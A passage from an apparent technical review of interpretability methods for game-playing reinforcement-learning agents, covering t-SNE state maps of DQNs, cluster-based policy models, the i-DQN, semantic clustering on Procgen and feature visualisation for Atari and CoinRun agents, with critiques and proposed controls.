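In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) applied the procedure to DQNs that played Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. They took 120,000 states with 512 activations each, reduced the activations to 50 principal components and ran Barnes–Hut t-SNE. A preprint of the study (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) gives a perplexity of 30 and 3,000 steps for t-SNE. The agent followed an $\epsilon$-greedy rule, usually taking the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one.

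Zahavy and colleagues built a viewer for the maps. Clicking a point brings up the game screen and a saliency map, and buttons move forwards and backwards through the game. They also wrote programs to extract features from the screen. For Breakout, the features were the positions of the paddle and ball, the ball's direction, the number of missing bricks, and whether there was a tunnel through the wall. They approximated the tunnel feature by checking for an empty column.

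On the Breakout map, Zahavy and colleagues numbered nine groups of clusters. In clusters 1 to 3, the agent is digging a tunnel on the left. A tunnel lets the ball bounce along the top of the wall, where it breaks many bricks with little risk of being lost. These three clusters differ in the position and direction of the ball. The estimated value rises as the tunnel gets deeper and peaks when the ball can get through. The agent then moves to clusters 4 to 7, which differ mainly in whether the ball is above or below the bricks. Clusters 8 and 9 contain the ends and beginnings of games.

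Zahavy and colleagues also made a three-dimensional map with an arrow from each state to the next. All the arrows from the digging clusters to the later ones passed through a single point. They interpret digging as an option, the reinforcement-learning term for a stretch of behaviour with its own starting and stopping conditions. They say the DQN learned this option without anyone programming it.

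Part of this pattern comes from the rules of Breakout. Bricks don't return until the player clears the screen, so any player, even one hitting bricks at random, can go from an unfinished tunnel to a finished one only once per screen. The agent's own contribution is that it reliably digs on the left. Mapping a random player's states with the same network could show how much of the rest is due to the agent.

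Cluster 7 came from a bug in the emulator, the program that runs the old game. Sometimes the ball passed through the tunnel before the agent had finished digging it. The network placed these states in a separate cluster and gave them high values, like other states with the ball above the wall. Zahavy and colleagues take this as a sign that the representation reflects the game's dynamics and not only its pixels. But a ball above an unbroken wall is also an unusual arrangement of pixels, which alone could produce a separate cluster. The high values support their reading better because they show that the network predicted the reward that usually follows when the ball is above the bricks.

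Colouring the points by time exposed a weakness in the agent's play. When few bricks remained, the agent kept returning to the same states because the ball bounced in a fixed pattern without hitting any bricks.

### Seaquest

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and collects divers before the oxygen runs out. Surfacing with six divers earns a large bonus, surfacing with one to five only refills the oxygen, and surfacing with none loses the player a life. The DQN scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts.

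The map separated states mainly by oxygen level and by whether the submarine had collected a diver. Several clusters contained different stages of the animation that plays when the submarine is destroyed. Two low-oxygen clusters contained states in which the oxygen bar was flickering.

After collecting a diver, the agent moved to a separate part of the map and kept shooting until the oxygen was low. Then it surfaced. Zahavy and colleagues call this a refuelling option. The agent could enter it from two regions, depending on how much oxygen was left, but all the arrows led out through one cluster. The agent hadn't learned the option perfectly, since in some states in another region it surfaced with plenty of oxygen left.

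The network therefore distinguished having a diver from not having one, but its value estimates hardly changed when a diver was available or on board. The distinction may still affect the choice of action, since the player loses a life by surfacing without a diver.

Saliency maps of single screens suggested that the network sometimes failed to detect a diver and sometimes misidentified one as an enemy, in which case the agent shot at it. The agent never collected more than two divers and, according to the preprint, never entered the bottom third of the screen. Zahavy and colleagues attribute this to the delay before the reward for a rescue and to reward clipping. DQN training reduces every reward above 1 to 1, so a bonus of hundreds of points counts the same as shooting a single enemy.

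The clusters are less tidy than this account suggests. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted *Graying the black box* and published the reviews, which concern the version first submitted. One reviewer noticed that related states can be spread over several clusters without obvious boundaries, and that the Seaquest map used the same number for clusters in different places. The researchers chose to label those clusters as one kind of state.

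### Pacman

In Pacman, an agent collects small bricks in a maze while ghosts chase it. Each corner has a bonus brick that is worth more points and briefly makes the ghosts harmless. The DQN's states clustered by the number of bricks left, and states in each cluster shared a pattern of remaining bricks and a location in the maze.

Zahavy and colleagues followed the agent from cluster to cluster and found that it collected the bonus bricks in the order bottom left, top right, bottom right, top left. They used a chart of collection times to confirm that it took each one at a particular stage of the game. In another cluster, the agent was hiding from the ghosts in the top left corner.

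The protection from ghosts might explain why the agent went for the corners, but the extra points can't. Because of reward clipping, a bonus brick worth 5 points counted as 1 in training, the same as an ordinary brick.

The map also contained a cluster of states in which a bonus box worth 100 points was visible, and the network gave these states low values. The preprint interprets this as a sign that the agent hadn't yet learned the right value function. One of the ICML reviewers asked whether reward clipping affected this reading, and the published article attributes the same cluster's low values to clipping. With clipping, the box is worth only as much as one brick, so a low estimate could be correct for the clipped rewards.

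### Start states and score digits

Zahavy and colleagues also proposed using the maps for debugging. At the start of a game, the DQN's input is missing earlier frames, so the program fills the gaps with zeros. These start states occupied small, separate regions of the maps, and Zahavy and colleagues report that the network gave them wrong values. They suggest repeating the first frame instead of using zeros.

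A separate region is unsurprising for mostly blank inputs and doesn't show that their values are wrong. An ICML reviewer asked what supported the claim that they are wrong, and the published article repeats it without comparing the estimates with actual returns. A simple way to compare them is to add up the clipped, discounted rewards the agent collects from each start state, average the totals over many games, and subtract that average from the estimate. The same calculation is needed for ordinary states as a baseline, because the network's estimates could be too high everywhere.

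The preprint also suggested changing how a DQN handles the end of a game by setting the training target to zero when the next state is terminal. An ICML reviewer asked whether DQNs already did this. DQNs do assign no value to anything after the end of a game, and the published article omits the suggestion.

Debugging with saliency maps also showed that the pixels of the score at the top of the Breakout screen influenced the network's value estimates. Clearing the first wall earns 448 points and brings up a second, identical wall, so the maximum is 896. The best DQNs of the time scored about 450. Zahavy and colleagues suspect that the influence of the score pixels keeps the agent from applying what it learned on the first wall to the second.

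This is possible, because on the first wall the score rises with every broken brick, so it helps predict how much reward is left. On the second wall, the score is high even though all the bricks are back. But lack of practice could also be the explanation for agents that rarely reach the second wall. Zahavy and colleagues suggest training an agent that can't see the score, which would help distinguish these explanations, but they didn't train one.

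The preprint describes two consecutive states that lay far apart on a Seaquest map. The score had three digits in the first and four in the second. An ICML reviewer pointed out that a pink object had also disappeared between the two screens, and the published article doesn't include the example. To find out which change separated the states, one could change only the digits on the saved screen and measure how far the activations move, then do the same with only the pink object.

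### What each tool contributed

The maps were one of several tools in the study, and some of its findings didn't depend on them:

| Finding | Main evidence | Contribution of the map |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent digs a tunnel | Watching it play | Separated the states before and after the tunnel |
| The ball sometimes passes through an unfinished tunnel | Screens from one cluster | Made a rare event easy to find |
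| The ball gets stuck in a repeated bounce | Time of each state, and the screens | Showed the agent returning to one region |
| Seaquest states divide by oxygen and divers | Hand-made features plotted on the map | Essential |
| The submarine stays out of the deepest water | Its recorded position | None needed |
| The network confuses divers with enemies | Saliency maps and watching play | Showed that divers hardly changed the estimated values |
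| The Pacman agent takes the bonus bricks in a fixed order | Collection times | Connected the order to groups of states |
| Value estimates depend on the score | Saliency maps | One ambiguous example |

Mnih and colleagues had already reported the tunnel strategy in 2015, with a video that shows it emerging after 600 games. In their plot of a game of Breakout, the agent's estimated value was about 17 while it cleared the lowest bricks, about 21 just before the ball broke through, and above 23 afterwards. This matches the rise in value that Zahavy and colleagues saw on their map, but seeing it required only a record of the values over time.

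The hand-made features also limit what a reader can find. Colouring a Seaquest map by oxygen shows whether the network separates states by oxygen, but a distinction that nobody has thought to measure may go unnoticed. Zahavy and colleagues found these features very useful and acknowledged that making them takes manual work. An ICML reviewer found the results convincing and thought the tool could save time compared with watching many replays, but criticised the process as largely manual. Methods that find the clusters automatically and model the transitions between them soon followed.

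### Grouping as an explanation of success

Zahavy and colleagues argue that DQNs succeed because they group states in a way that lets an agent learn a suitable policy for each region. If this explanation is right, an agent with worse grouping should play worse, but the study does not include that comparison.

The paper's own results give reason to doubt this, because the Seaquest agent scored a twentieth of what experts score, yet its map also had clusters and a refuelling option. Zahavy and colleagues could reply that this agent grouped its states badly, since it failed to value rescued divers properly. To support that reply, they would need to measure how well strong and weak agents group their states without knowing the agents' scores.

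The analysis also has no control for structure that training didn't create. Screens with similar amounts of oxygen look similar, and the number of bricks in Pacman only goes down, so maps of the raw pixels or of an untrained network might have some of the same clusters. Any shared clusters couldn't explain why the trained agent plays better than an untrained one.

Most importantly, nobody in the study altered the representation and measured the effect on play. For two groups of states, let $u$ be the direction of length 1 that points from the average activations of one group to those of the other, and let $m$ be the average over both. Replacing the activations $h$ with

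$$h' = h - \big((h-m)\cdot u\big)\,u$$

removes the difference between the two averages and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. If the distinction matters, the agent should play worse with $h'$ than with $h$, and worse than it does after a change of the same size in a random direction.

In a DQN, this changes the value of action $a$ by $-(w_a\cdot u)\,((h-m)\cdot u)$. Suppose a state lies 3 units from $m$ along $u$. If $w_a\cdot u$ is 0.5 for both "left" and "right", both values fall by 1.5 and the choice between them stays the same. If it is 0.5 for "left" and 0.1 for "right", the values fall by 1.5 and 0.3, which can change the choice. A clear gap between two clusters may therefore have a large effect on behaviour or none at all.

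One ICML reviewer wanted Zahavy and colleagues to implement and test their suggestions, which included learning a separate control rule for each cluster. If such an agent had played better, that would have shown that the clusters are useful, but not that they are the reason for the original agent's success.

### Choosing whose play to map

The submarine never went to the bottom of the Seaquest screen, so a map of the agent's own play can't show how the network represents a submarine there. This could matter to someone who wants to know whether the network undervalues those states or the agent hasn't learned to reach them.

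States from a human player, a random player or another agent can fill such gaps. These states may not resemble any in the network's training data, so it helps to use a different marker for each source and to keep the original distances. Another way to reach rare states is to save the game at many points and let the agent continue from unusual positions.

Random actions also affect which states are sampled. When Mnih and colleagues measured their agents' scores, 5 per cent of actions were random, or about one every 1.3 seconds at 15 decisions a second. They used random actions and varied starts to reduce the risk of overfitting during evaluation. Random actions add variety to a map, but some states will result from them rather than from the agent's choices. Recording which actions were random makes it possible to identify these states.

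Comparing several agents with t-SNE is harder than mapping one. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018), which presents software for studying many trained Atari agents, notes that a t-SNE map of activations relies on one agent's representation and that it isn't clear how to extend it to several. Unit 17 in one network has no particular connection with unit 17 in another, so a distance between the two networks' activations has no meaning.

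To compare how two networks group states, one can run the same saved states through both and count how many of each state's ten nearest neighbours are the same in the two layers. Networks that share six neighbours on average group the states much more similarly than networks that share one. This comparison doesn't use a map, so it doesn't depend on how t-SNE arranges the clusters.

### Consecutive frames

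t-SNE treats its inputs as a plain list of points, but an agent's states come in sequences. Two consecutive DQN states share three of their four frames, so their activations are usually similar. Mnih and colleagues trained on randomly chosen past experiences partly because consecutive ones are so strongly correlated. A map of every state from a few games brings the same correlation back.

At a perplexity of 30, Barnes–Hut t-SNE uses 90 neighbours for each point. An agent that makes 15 decisions a second produces 90 states in six seconds. In the worst case, all of a state's neighbours come from within three seconds of it, and the map shows short stretches of play instead of kinds of situation. At that rate, the 120,000 states used by Zahavy and colleagues would be only about two and a quarter hours of play.

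Colouring the points by game is a quick way to check what a cluster represents. A cluster with states from dozens of games probably represents a recurring situation, while one from a single game may be just a continuous stretch of play. Keeping only one state every two seconds is a stronger remedy. This leaves about 4,000 of the 120,000 states, and collecting 120,000 at this rate would take about 67 hours of game time, though an emulator can run faster than real time. Another option is to keep all the states but prevent t-SNE from treating states from the same few seconds as neighbours.

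Thinning the sample removes the step-by-step transitions that Zahavy and colleagues drew as arrows. To keep them, it is best to save every state, build the map from the thinned sample, and then place the remaining states beside their nearest neighbours.

### Which layer to record

Both DQN studies used the last hidden layer, from which the network calculates its action values. Earlier layers are closer to the pixels, and a map of them may separate screens by details that later layers discard.

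Comparing layers can show where a grouping arises. Seaquest states might already be grouped by oxygen in the pixels, in which case the network has only preserved a visible difference. If the grouping appears only in the last hidden layer, the network has brought together states that look different, as Mnih and colleagues claim for the late screens in Space Invaders. They judged that difference by eye, but it could be measured by counting how many of a state's nearest neighbours in the last layer are also its nearest neighbours in the pixels.

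### Agents with memory

A DQN bases each decision on only the last four frames. Many later agents use a recurrent network, which passes some of its activations on to the next time step, so the same screen can produce different activations depending on what happened before. To capture this difference, a researcher has to record the recurrent activations as well as the layers that process the current image.

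In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) used t-SNE to map the states of agents that play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the first-person game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flags home, and a program generates the playing area for each game. Each agent has two recurrent networks, one that updates at every step, 15 times a second, and a slower one that initially updates every 5 to 20 steps. It also has an external memory it can read and write.

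Jaderberg and colleagues ran t-SNE on the activations of both recurrent networks. The points clustered by who had the flags, the kind of room the agent was in, and whether it was waiting to re-enter the game after an opponent had tagged it. They coloured one copy of the map by the return the agent went on to receive and another by its estimate of that return, so a reader can see where the estimates were wrong. The discussion of start states in *Graying the black box* lacks this comparison.

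However, these clusters are not good evidence of memory, because an agent with no memory could separate many of the same situations from the current image. The agent's screen shows the status of the flags, and the rooms in indoor areas are colour-coded, with red and blue bases, grey empty rooms and yellow corridors.

Jaderberg and colleagues got better evidence from a different test. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent had seen its teammate, and asked them about the distant and recent past, the present and the future, making 200 in all. For each of the 200, they trained a linear classifier to predict the answer from the recurrent activations, using 4.5 million moments of play. They tested each classifier on whole games it hadn't seen, so it couldn't score well just by matching a moment to the one before it.

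They report that the agent's activations were particularly informative about the past. The classifier scored 91 per cent at detecting from these activations whether both flags were lying away from their bases, compared with 70 per cent for a simpler agent trained by playing against itself. This score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random "yes" moment above a random "no" moment, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The result shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the agent uses it.

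Jaderberg and colleagues also looked for single units that track one fact about the game, and found one that was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. For each fact, they chose the unit and threshold that best predicted it, and counted the unit as distinctly selective if it predicted the fact correctly more than 97 per cent of the time over 100 games. This standard is easier to meet for rare events. If a teammate held the flag for only 2 per cent of a game, a rule that always predicted "no" would be correct 98 per cent of the time. Judging selectivity therefore also requires the unit's activations with and without the event, which Jaderberg and colleagues plot for selected units. After about 45,000 training games, information about some of these facts was spread over many units, and by about 200,000 games a single unit carried it.

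## Turning a map of states into a testable model of the policy

Zahavy and colleagues concluded from their Breakout map that digging a tunnel is a distinct stage of the agent's play, with its own beginning and end. This description is hard to prove wrong, because anyone who finds an exception can redraw the clusters to fit it. It becomes testable once someone fixes the clusters and estimates how often the agent moves from each one to the others. Suppose the estimates imply that nine in ten departures from the digging cluster lead to one particular cluster. We would then expect about 90 such moves in 100 departures in new games, give or take about 3, and a count of only 70 would mean the model is wrong.

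The same three researchers soon built such a model in *Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016). They again mapped 120,000 DQN states from each of Breakout and Pacman, but grouped them with an algorithm instead of by hand.

### Clustering with temporal neighbours

A variant of k-means groups the states into 20 clusters using each state's two map coordinates and the DQN's estimate of its value.

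Ordinary k-means ignores the order of the states. If a state near the border of two clusters gets a different label from the states just before and after it, the agent appears to leave a cluster and return at once, although nothing has changed in the game. The variant therefore also considers the neighbouring states in time. A simple way to write such a rule, for a state $x_p$ and centres $\mu_j$, is

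$$\text{cluster}(p) = \arg\min_j \sum_{t=-w}^{w}\|x_{p+t}-\mu_j\|^2,$$

where the window $w$ is 2 in the experiments, so two states on either side also count. Take five consecutive states at positions 0, 1, 3, 1 and 0 on a line, with centres at 0 and 5. The middle state is closer to the centre at 5, and ordinary k-means would put it there. But the squared distances of all five add up to 11 for the centre at 0 and 86 for the centre at 5, so the time-aware rule keeps it with its neighbours.

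A rule that favours giving consecutive states the same label removes spurious transitions, but it can also absorb a real event that lasts only one or two steps. Ben Zrihem and colleagues observe that the agent moves from each cluster to only a few others, and take this as a sign that the clusters are localised in time. The rule would produce some of that pattern on almost any recording, which weakens the finding.

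### The semi-aggregated model

A Markov decision process describes a task in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. In a semi-Markov process, moving from one state to the next can take a varying number of time steps. Ben Zrihem and colleagues treat each cluster as a single state and call the result a semi-aggregated Markov decision process. Because the trained DQN's policy is fixed, the model at first contains no choices, only the probability $P_{ij}$ of moving from cluster $i$ to cluster $j$ and the reward collected during the move.

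The model makes the strong assumption that the next cluster depends only on the current one. Suppose the agent leaves cluster C for D half the time and for E the other half. If it goes to D nine times out of ten after arriving from A, and to E nine times out of ten after arriving from B, the model has merged two situations that the agent treats differently. Counting departures from each cluster separately for each previous cluster would reveal this.

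The value of a cluster is the discounted reward $r_i$ from the current stay plus the discounted value of whatever follows. If every stay lasts $k$ steps,

$$v = r + \gamma^k P v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = (I-\gamma^k P)^{-1} r,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The formula in *Visualizing Dynamics* has a plus sign instead, $(I+\gamma^k P)^{-1}r$, which is wrong. For example, let every stay last ten steps and earn a discounted reward of 1, with $\gamma=0.99$. Then $\gamma^k$ is 0.904 and the correct value of every cluster is 10.5. The printed formula gives 0.53, which is less than the agent earns in the first stay alone. This is probably a misprint. If the program used the same sign, though, the study's comparisons of values are invalid.

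The formula also uses a single $k$, although stays differ in length. At $\gamma=0.99$, a stay of 5 steps multiplies the value that follows by 0.95, and a stay of 50 steps by 0.61. Ben Zrihem and colleagues do use a separate duration for each transition when they calculate the best move from each cluster.

### Measures of a good model

They ran the clustering for 160 iterations and kept the model with the lowest entropy,

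$$e = -\sum_i |C_i| \sum_j P_{ij}\log P_{ij},$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of states in cluster $i$. Entropy is low when one can usually predict where the agent goes next. A cluster with two exits taken with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and one with two equally likely exits has 0.69. If the first cluster has 3,000 states and the second 1,000, the average per state is 0.42.

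Ben Zrihem and colleagues justify this choice by noting that a DQN's policy and the Atari emulator are both deterministic, so the right model should be nearly deterministic too. However, they recorded the agent with an $\epsilon$-greedy policy, which takes some random actions. Moves between clusters can also look random even when moves between individual states are deterministic, because a cluster may contain some screens with the ball going left and others with it going right.

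Minimising entropy also rewards long stays if $P$ includes the probability of staying put, as one of their other measures implies. A cluster that the agent leaves on one step in ten, always for the same destination, then also has an entropy of 0.33. If the agent leaves on one step in a hundred, the entropy drops to 0.06, although the destination is no more predictable. Calculating the entropy from departures alone would avoid this.

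The study defines three further measures:

| Measure | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | $\sum_i \min_j \|x_i-\mu_j\|^2$ | How spread out the states in each cluster are |
| Intensity factor | $\sum_j P_{jj}/\sum_i P_{ji}$ | How much of the movement that starts in each cluster stays inside it |
| Value error | $\|v^{\text{DQN}}-v^{\text{model}}\|/\|v^{\text{DQN}}\|$ | How far the model's values are from the DQN's average estimates |

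If the DQN's average estimates for two clusters are 10 and 6, and the model's values are 9 and 7, the value error is 0.12.

None of these measures is enough alone. A model with a single cluster has zero entropy because the agent has no other cluster to move to. Random labels can have a value error close to zero, because every cluster then has about the same average estimate and the model predicts about the same value for each (provided the DQN's estimates are right on average). But random labels also give high entropy, about 3.0 nats for 20 clusters of equal size, which is the maximum. A convincing model needs low entropy, low value error and clusters compact enough to describe.

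### Results on Breakout and Pacman

Ben Zrihem and colleagues drew each model as a graph on top of the t-SNE map, placing each cluster at the average position of its points. They also averaged the screens in each cluster. In Breakout, cluster 10 had one main exit, and its average screen showed the agent carving the left tunnel. Clusters 6 and 16 had more exits and confusing average screens. In Pacman, clusters corresponded to parts of the maze; cluster 19, for example, matched the north-west. The algorithm recovered the Breakout tunnel without hand-made features, but a person still had to recognise it in the average screen.

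They report three quantitative checks:

- The model's values correlated highly with the DQN's.
- In most clusters, games in which the agent more often made the move the model rates best also earned more reward.
- The model's best moves matched the transitions in the highest-scoring games better than those in the lowest-scoring ones.

The last two checks are partly circular if they use the same games to estimate the model and to test it. If a move happened to precede high rewards in those games, the model's estimate for that move will be higher, and the same rewards will then count as evidence that the estimate was right. Estimating the model from half the games and testing it on the other half would remove the problem.

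A more basic limitation is that the algorithm clusters the map instead of the 512 original activations. t-SNE can split a continuous group or exaggerate a faint division, and these errors carry over to the clusters. Repeating the analysis on the activations, or on the 50 principal components already calculated, would show which clusters depend on the map. Ben Zrihem and colleagues call the study a work in progress and say it mainly lacks quantitative results for its different criteria. The study is best read as a way to state claims about a policy precisely, with early evidence from two games.

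### A Q-network with readable keys

Other researchers change the agent so that it uses its groups of states to calculate values. *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (Annasamy and Sycara, 2018) introduces the i-DQN, which replaces the DQN's final layer with a table. The table has 20 keys for each action. Each key is a list of 256 numbers that training adjusts, and it has a fixed value drawn at random between −25 and 25 beforehand.

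The network turns the state into its own list of 256 numbers, $h(s)$, and compares it with the keys $h_i^a$ for action $a$:

$$w_i^a = \frac{\exp(h(s)\cdot h_i^a)}{\sum_j \exp(h(s)\cdot h_j^a)}, \qquad Q(s,a)=\sum_i w_i^a v_i.$$

If three keys have values of −10, 5 and 25, and dot products of 0, 1 and 3, their weights are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, and the action's value is the weighted sum, 21.2. The state belongs mostly to the third key. Groups of states based on these weights can't be artefacts of a map, because the network uses the same weights to calculate its values.

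Training combines four losses. The first is the usual Q-learning error, and the second applies the same idea to the whole distribution of weights. A diversity loss stops the network from relying on a few keys. A reconstruction loss trains a decoder to rebuild the game frames from $h(s)$. After training, Annasamy and Sycara ran the decoder on the keys themselves to show what each one represents, independent of any input.

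In Ms. Pac-Man, the pictures for keys worth 25 showed yellow blobs in many places. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that these were remembered positions of Pacman, and that the agent chooses a direction because it recognises the position. To measure how well the pictures explain the agent's choices, they compared each game screen with the decoded pictures and used the comparison to predict an action. The best version's predictions matched the agent's actions 31 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for random choices among nine actions.

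Random choice is too low a baseline, however. Three of the nine actions made up nearly 65 per cent of the agent's moves, so always guessing the most common action would match the agent at least 21 per cent of the time. Annasamy and Sycara write that a score of 80 to 90 per cent would have suggested memorisation. A lower score can't rule it out, though, because they attribute the shortfall partly to the decoder, which had never received a key during training.

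Their other test could have refuted the memorisation reading. They placed an extra pellet next to a path the agent had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, they inverted the triangle of enemy ships that the agent usually faced, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them. Both results fit the memorisation reading, but they come from a few handmade situations and from agents trained on only 10 million frames.

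After those 10 million frames, the i-DQN scored higher than the researchers' own Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, in all eight games they tried. In Ms. Pac-Man, the i-DQN scored 6,132 and the Double DQN scored 2,251. This doesn't show that the table improves play, because the i-DQN also explored differently, favouring actions whose values were uncertain. The i-DQN also took about twice as long to train. When Annasamy and Sycara raised the weight of the reconstruction loss from 0.05 to 0.5 and then 5, the pictures became clearer but the Ms. Pac-Man score fell to 3,245 and then 3,013.

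### Semantic clustering on Procgen

Atari games have fixed scenes, so two screens that mean the same thing usually also look the same. If a network places all the tunnel-digging screens of Breakout together, it may have grouped them by what the agent is doing or just by matching pixels. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, therefore used Procgen, a set of games with procedurally generated levels, where the agent may make the same small jump in front of different platforms and backgrounds. A cluster of such jumps from many levels is better evidence of grouping by meaning, although the levels still share some images, such as the agent and the objects it touches.

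Their agent learns its map while it learns to play. As Zhang and colleagues outline the design, a state passes through these stages:

1. A feature extractor turns the screen into a list of activations.
2. A second network reduces the list to two coordinates.
3. A vector quantiser replaces the coordinates with the nearest entry in a short list of learned points, called a codebook. The number of that entry is the state's cluster.
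4. The agent combines the cluster's code with the original activations and chooses an action.

A control factor keeps the clusters' influence small early in training and then increases it, because early clusters are unreliable and could disrupt learning.

Zhang and colleagues report that their clusters remained well separated with half as many states and with different random seeds, while t-SNE maps broke into fragments and changed. Part of this advantage comes from the design, because a trained network, unlike t-SNE, gives a state the same coordinates regardless of which other states are on the map. Training a second agent from new random weights and checking whether it forms the same clusters would be more informative.

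In Ninja, a platform game, one cluster contained small jumps and another contained moments when the agent touched a mushroom. The same clusters recurred in different episodes. Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate the clusters on a five-point scale. Average ratings were between about 4.1 and 4.5 for three statements: that the clips in a cluster show the same skill, that they match its written description, and that the clusters help people understand the agent's decisions.

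These are good ratings, but it is easier to agree with a description than to use it to recognise clips. A stricter test would be to mix clips from all the clusters and ask people to match each one to a description. With eight clusters, random guesses would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. Wrong answers would show which clusters people confuse.

Agents with the clustering module scored about as well as agents trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of codebook entries, and this did not harm performance either. These scores don't show that the agent uses the clusters, because the policy also receives the original activations and could learn to ignore the code. One could test whether it does by giving the policy the code of a different cluster and counting how often its action changes.

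The published version, *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering* (2025), presents the module as revealing semantic clustering within deep reinforcement learning. Extending this to ordinary agents is a further claim, because a module trained to form clusters may create some of the grouping it displays. Blocking the module's training signal from reaching the feature extractor separates the grouping the agent learns on its own from the grouping the module creates, since the activations then develop without any pressure to form clusters.

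### Costs and refuting results

| Method | Cost | Reading | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-aggregated model | Recording, mapping and clustering the states of an agent that already exists | The agent moves between a few stages in predictable ways | In new games the exits occur at different rates, or depend on the previous cluster |
| i-DQN | Training a new agent, about twice as slowly, with worse play if the pictures are to be clearer | The agent memorises positions of objects | The agent responds sensibly when someone moves or adds objects |
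| Semantic clustering | Training a new agent, with little effect on the score | The agent groups situations by meaning | People can't match new clips to the descriptions, or an untrained network groups the clips equally well |

Only the semi-aggregated model applies to an agent as it is. The other two methods describe agents built to be easier to describe, and an ordinary DQN or PPO agent with the same score may organise its states differently. Someone who has to explain an existing agent could train one of these as a stand-in, but before relying on it would have to check how often the two agents choose the same action on the same saved states, especially in the situations the explanation is about.

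## Applying feature visualisation to agents

Game-playing agents often have convolutional networks like those of image models, so researchers tried feature visualisation on them to see what the units detect on the screen, which a map of the agent's states does not show. This mostly failed, and the methods that replaced it use screens from the agent's own play, or a second network trained to imitate those screens.

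### Synthetic inputs for Atari agents

For *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Petroski Such and colleagues collected agents trained by seven algorithms on 55 Atari games and connected them to Lucid, a software library for feature visualisation. These agents receive four grey frames at a time, so the procedure starts from four frames of noise and adjusts them together. The researchers regularised most pictures only by shifting them randomly by a few pixels between steps. For some, they added a total variation penalty and a penalty that pushes irrelevant pixels towards zero.

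They made pictures for DQN and for Rainbow, a later agent that combines several improvements to DQN. The results varied by layer:

- **First convolutional layer.** In Seaquest, the units of both agents appeared to detect edges.
- **Third convolutional layer.** The Pong pictures contained vertical lines and small objects that resembled balls. The Seaquest pictures seemed to show particular objects and blinking.
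- **First fully connected layer.** In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, one Rainbow unit seemed to capture the lanes.
- **Output layer.** One Rainbow output in Seaquest gave a picture with a recognisable submarine and seabed. DQN's outputs gave nothing readable.

Each DQN output estimates the value of one action, while Rainbow's outputs estimate how likely different returns are. The readable picture in effect maximises the probability of a low return, and a disaster may have a more definite appearance than a situation in which moving left has a high value.

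Petroski Such and colleagues compared some synthetic pictures with the patches of real frames that most activated the same unit. For one Rainbow unit, the synthetic picture contained objects that blink from frame to frame, and the real patches showed the submarine blinking just before it ran out of oxygen. For another unit, the real patches showed the submarine close to the surface, which was not apparent from the synthetic picture.

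The researchers found their clearest unit in a video of a third agent's activations beside its game of Seaquest, rather than by synthesising images. The activation of this unit, in the third convolutional layer, tracked the submarine, and the real image patches that activated it most strongly confirmed this. The published pictures show the first few units of each layer, which limits cherry-picking, but the researchers tuned the regularisation by hand to improve some of the pictures.

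Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had less success. They tried total variation, blurring, shifts, rotations, scaling and cropping on a DQN, but the resulting images never looked like the game. This is consistent with the Atari Zoo study, where the visualisations that failed were also of DQN outputs.

### Clouds of colour in CoinRun

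CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past enemies, lava and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of the level. The game generates each level at random. Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on it with PPO for about two billion time steps, until it failed only about one level in 200.

The agent has no memory and receives a single colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. The shades of two small squares in the top left corner show the agent's horizontal and vertical speed. The only reward is for collecting the coin, so the value function estimates the probability of finishing the level, discounted by the time it will take. The network has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Most of the analysis concerns the third convolutional layer, named 2b, which has 32 channels.

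For the first layer, gradient ascent gave pictures comparable to those from GoogLeNet. A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of pixels, so the best image simply reproduces its weights. For deeper layers, the procedure gave featureless clouds of colour. Hilton and colleagues tried to improve them in several ways:

- They made the random shifts larger and smaller. They considered rotation and scaling less suitable, since CoinRun's own images never appear rotated or rescaled.
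- They penalised strong first-layer activations, because the clouds contained patches of pure black, white, red and other extreme colours. The patches shrank, but the pictures became no clearer.
- They changed the target to a combination of channels, or to the activations of a real reference image.
- They retrained the agent with randomly generated artwork for the game's objects, and with noise added to its images.
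- They briefly tried adversarial training, which makes a network resist adversarial examples.

None of this noticeably improved the pictures. Hilton and colleagues believe this is because CoinRun requires little visual ability. An agent can tell a buzzsaw from a box by a small arrangement of pixels that only buzzsaws have. This shortcut works on every image the game produces, but gradient ascent searches all possible images, and many meaningless patterns can contain the same arrangement. Rupprecht and colleagues similarly suggest that their agents' features are too simple to reconstruct a game screen.

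Two observations fit this explanation. In one CoinRun image, ten combinations of position and channel accounted for over 80 per cent of the attribution for the value function, as expected if the network recognises objects from a few pixels. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents whose convolutional filters kept their random starting weights. In the simplest version of Pong, these agents passed everything relevant through one to three of the 64 units in the next layer. A few crude signals may therefore be enough for some games.

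The failed attempt with random artwork is harder to interpret. Random artwork should have made shortcuts less useful, yet the pictures stayed the same. Hilton and colleagues argue that the agent could still use shortcuts to solve the altered game. Longer adversarial training would be a better test, since image models trained adversarially give clearer pictures.

### Dataset examples for combinations of channels

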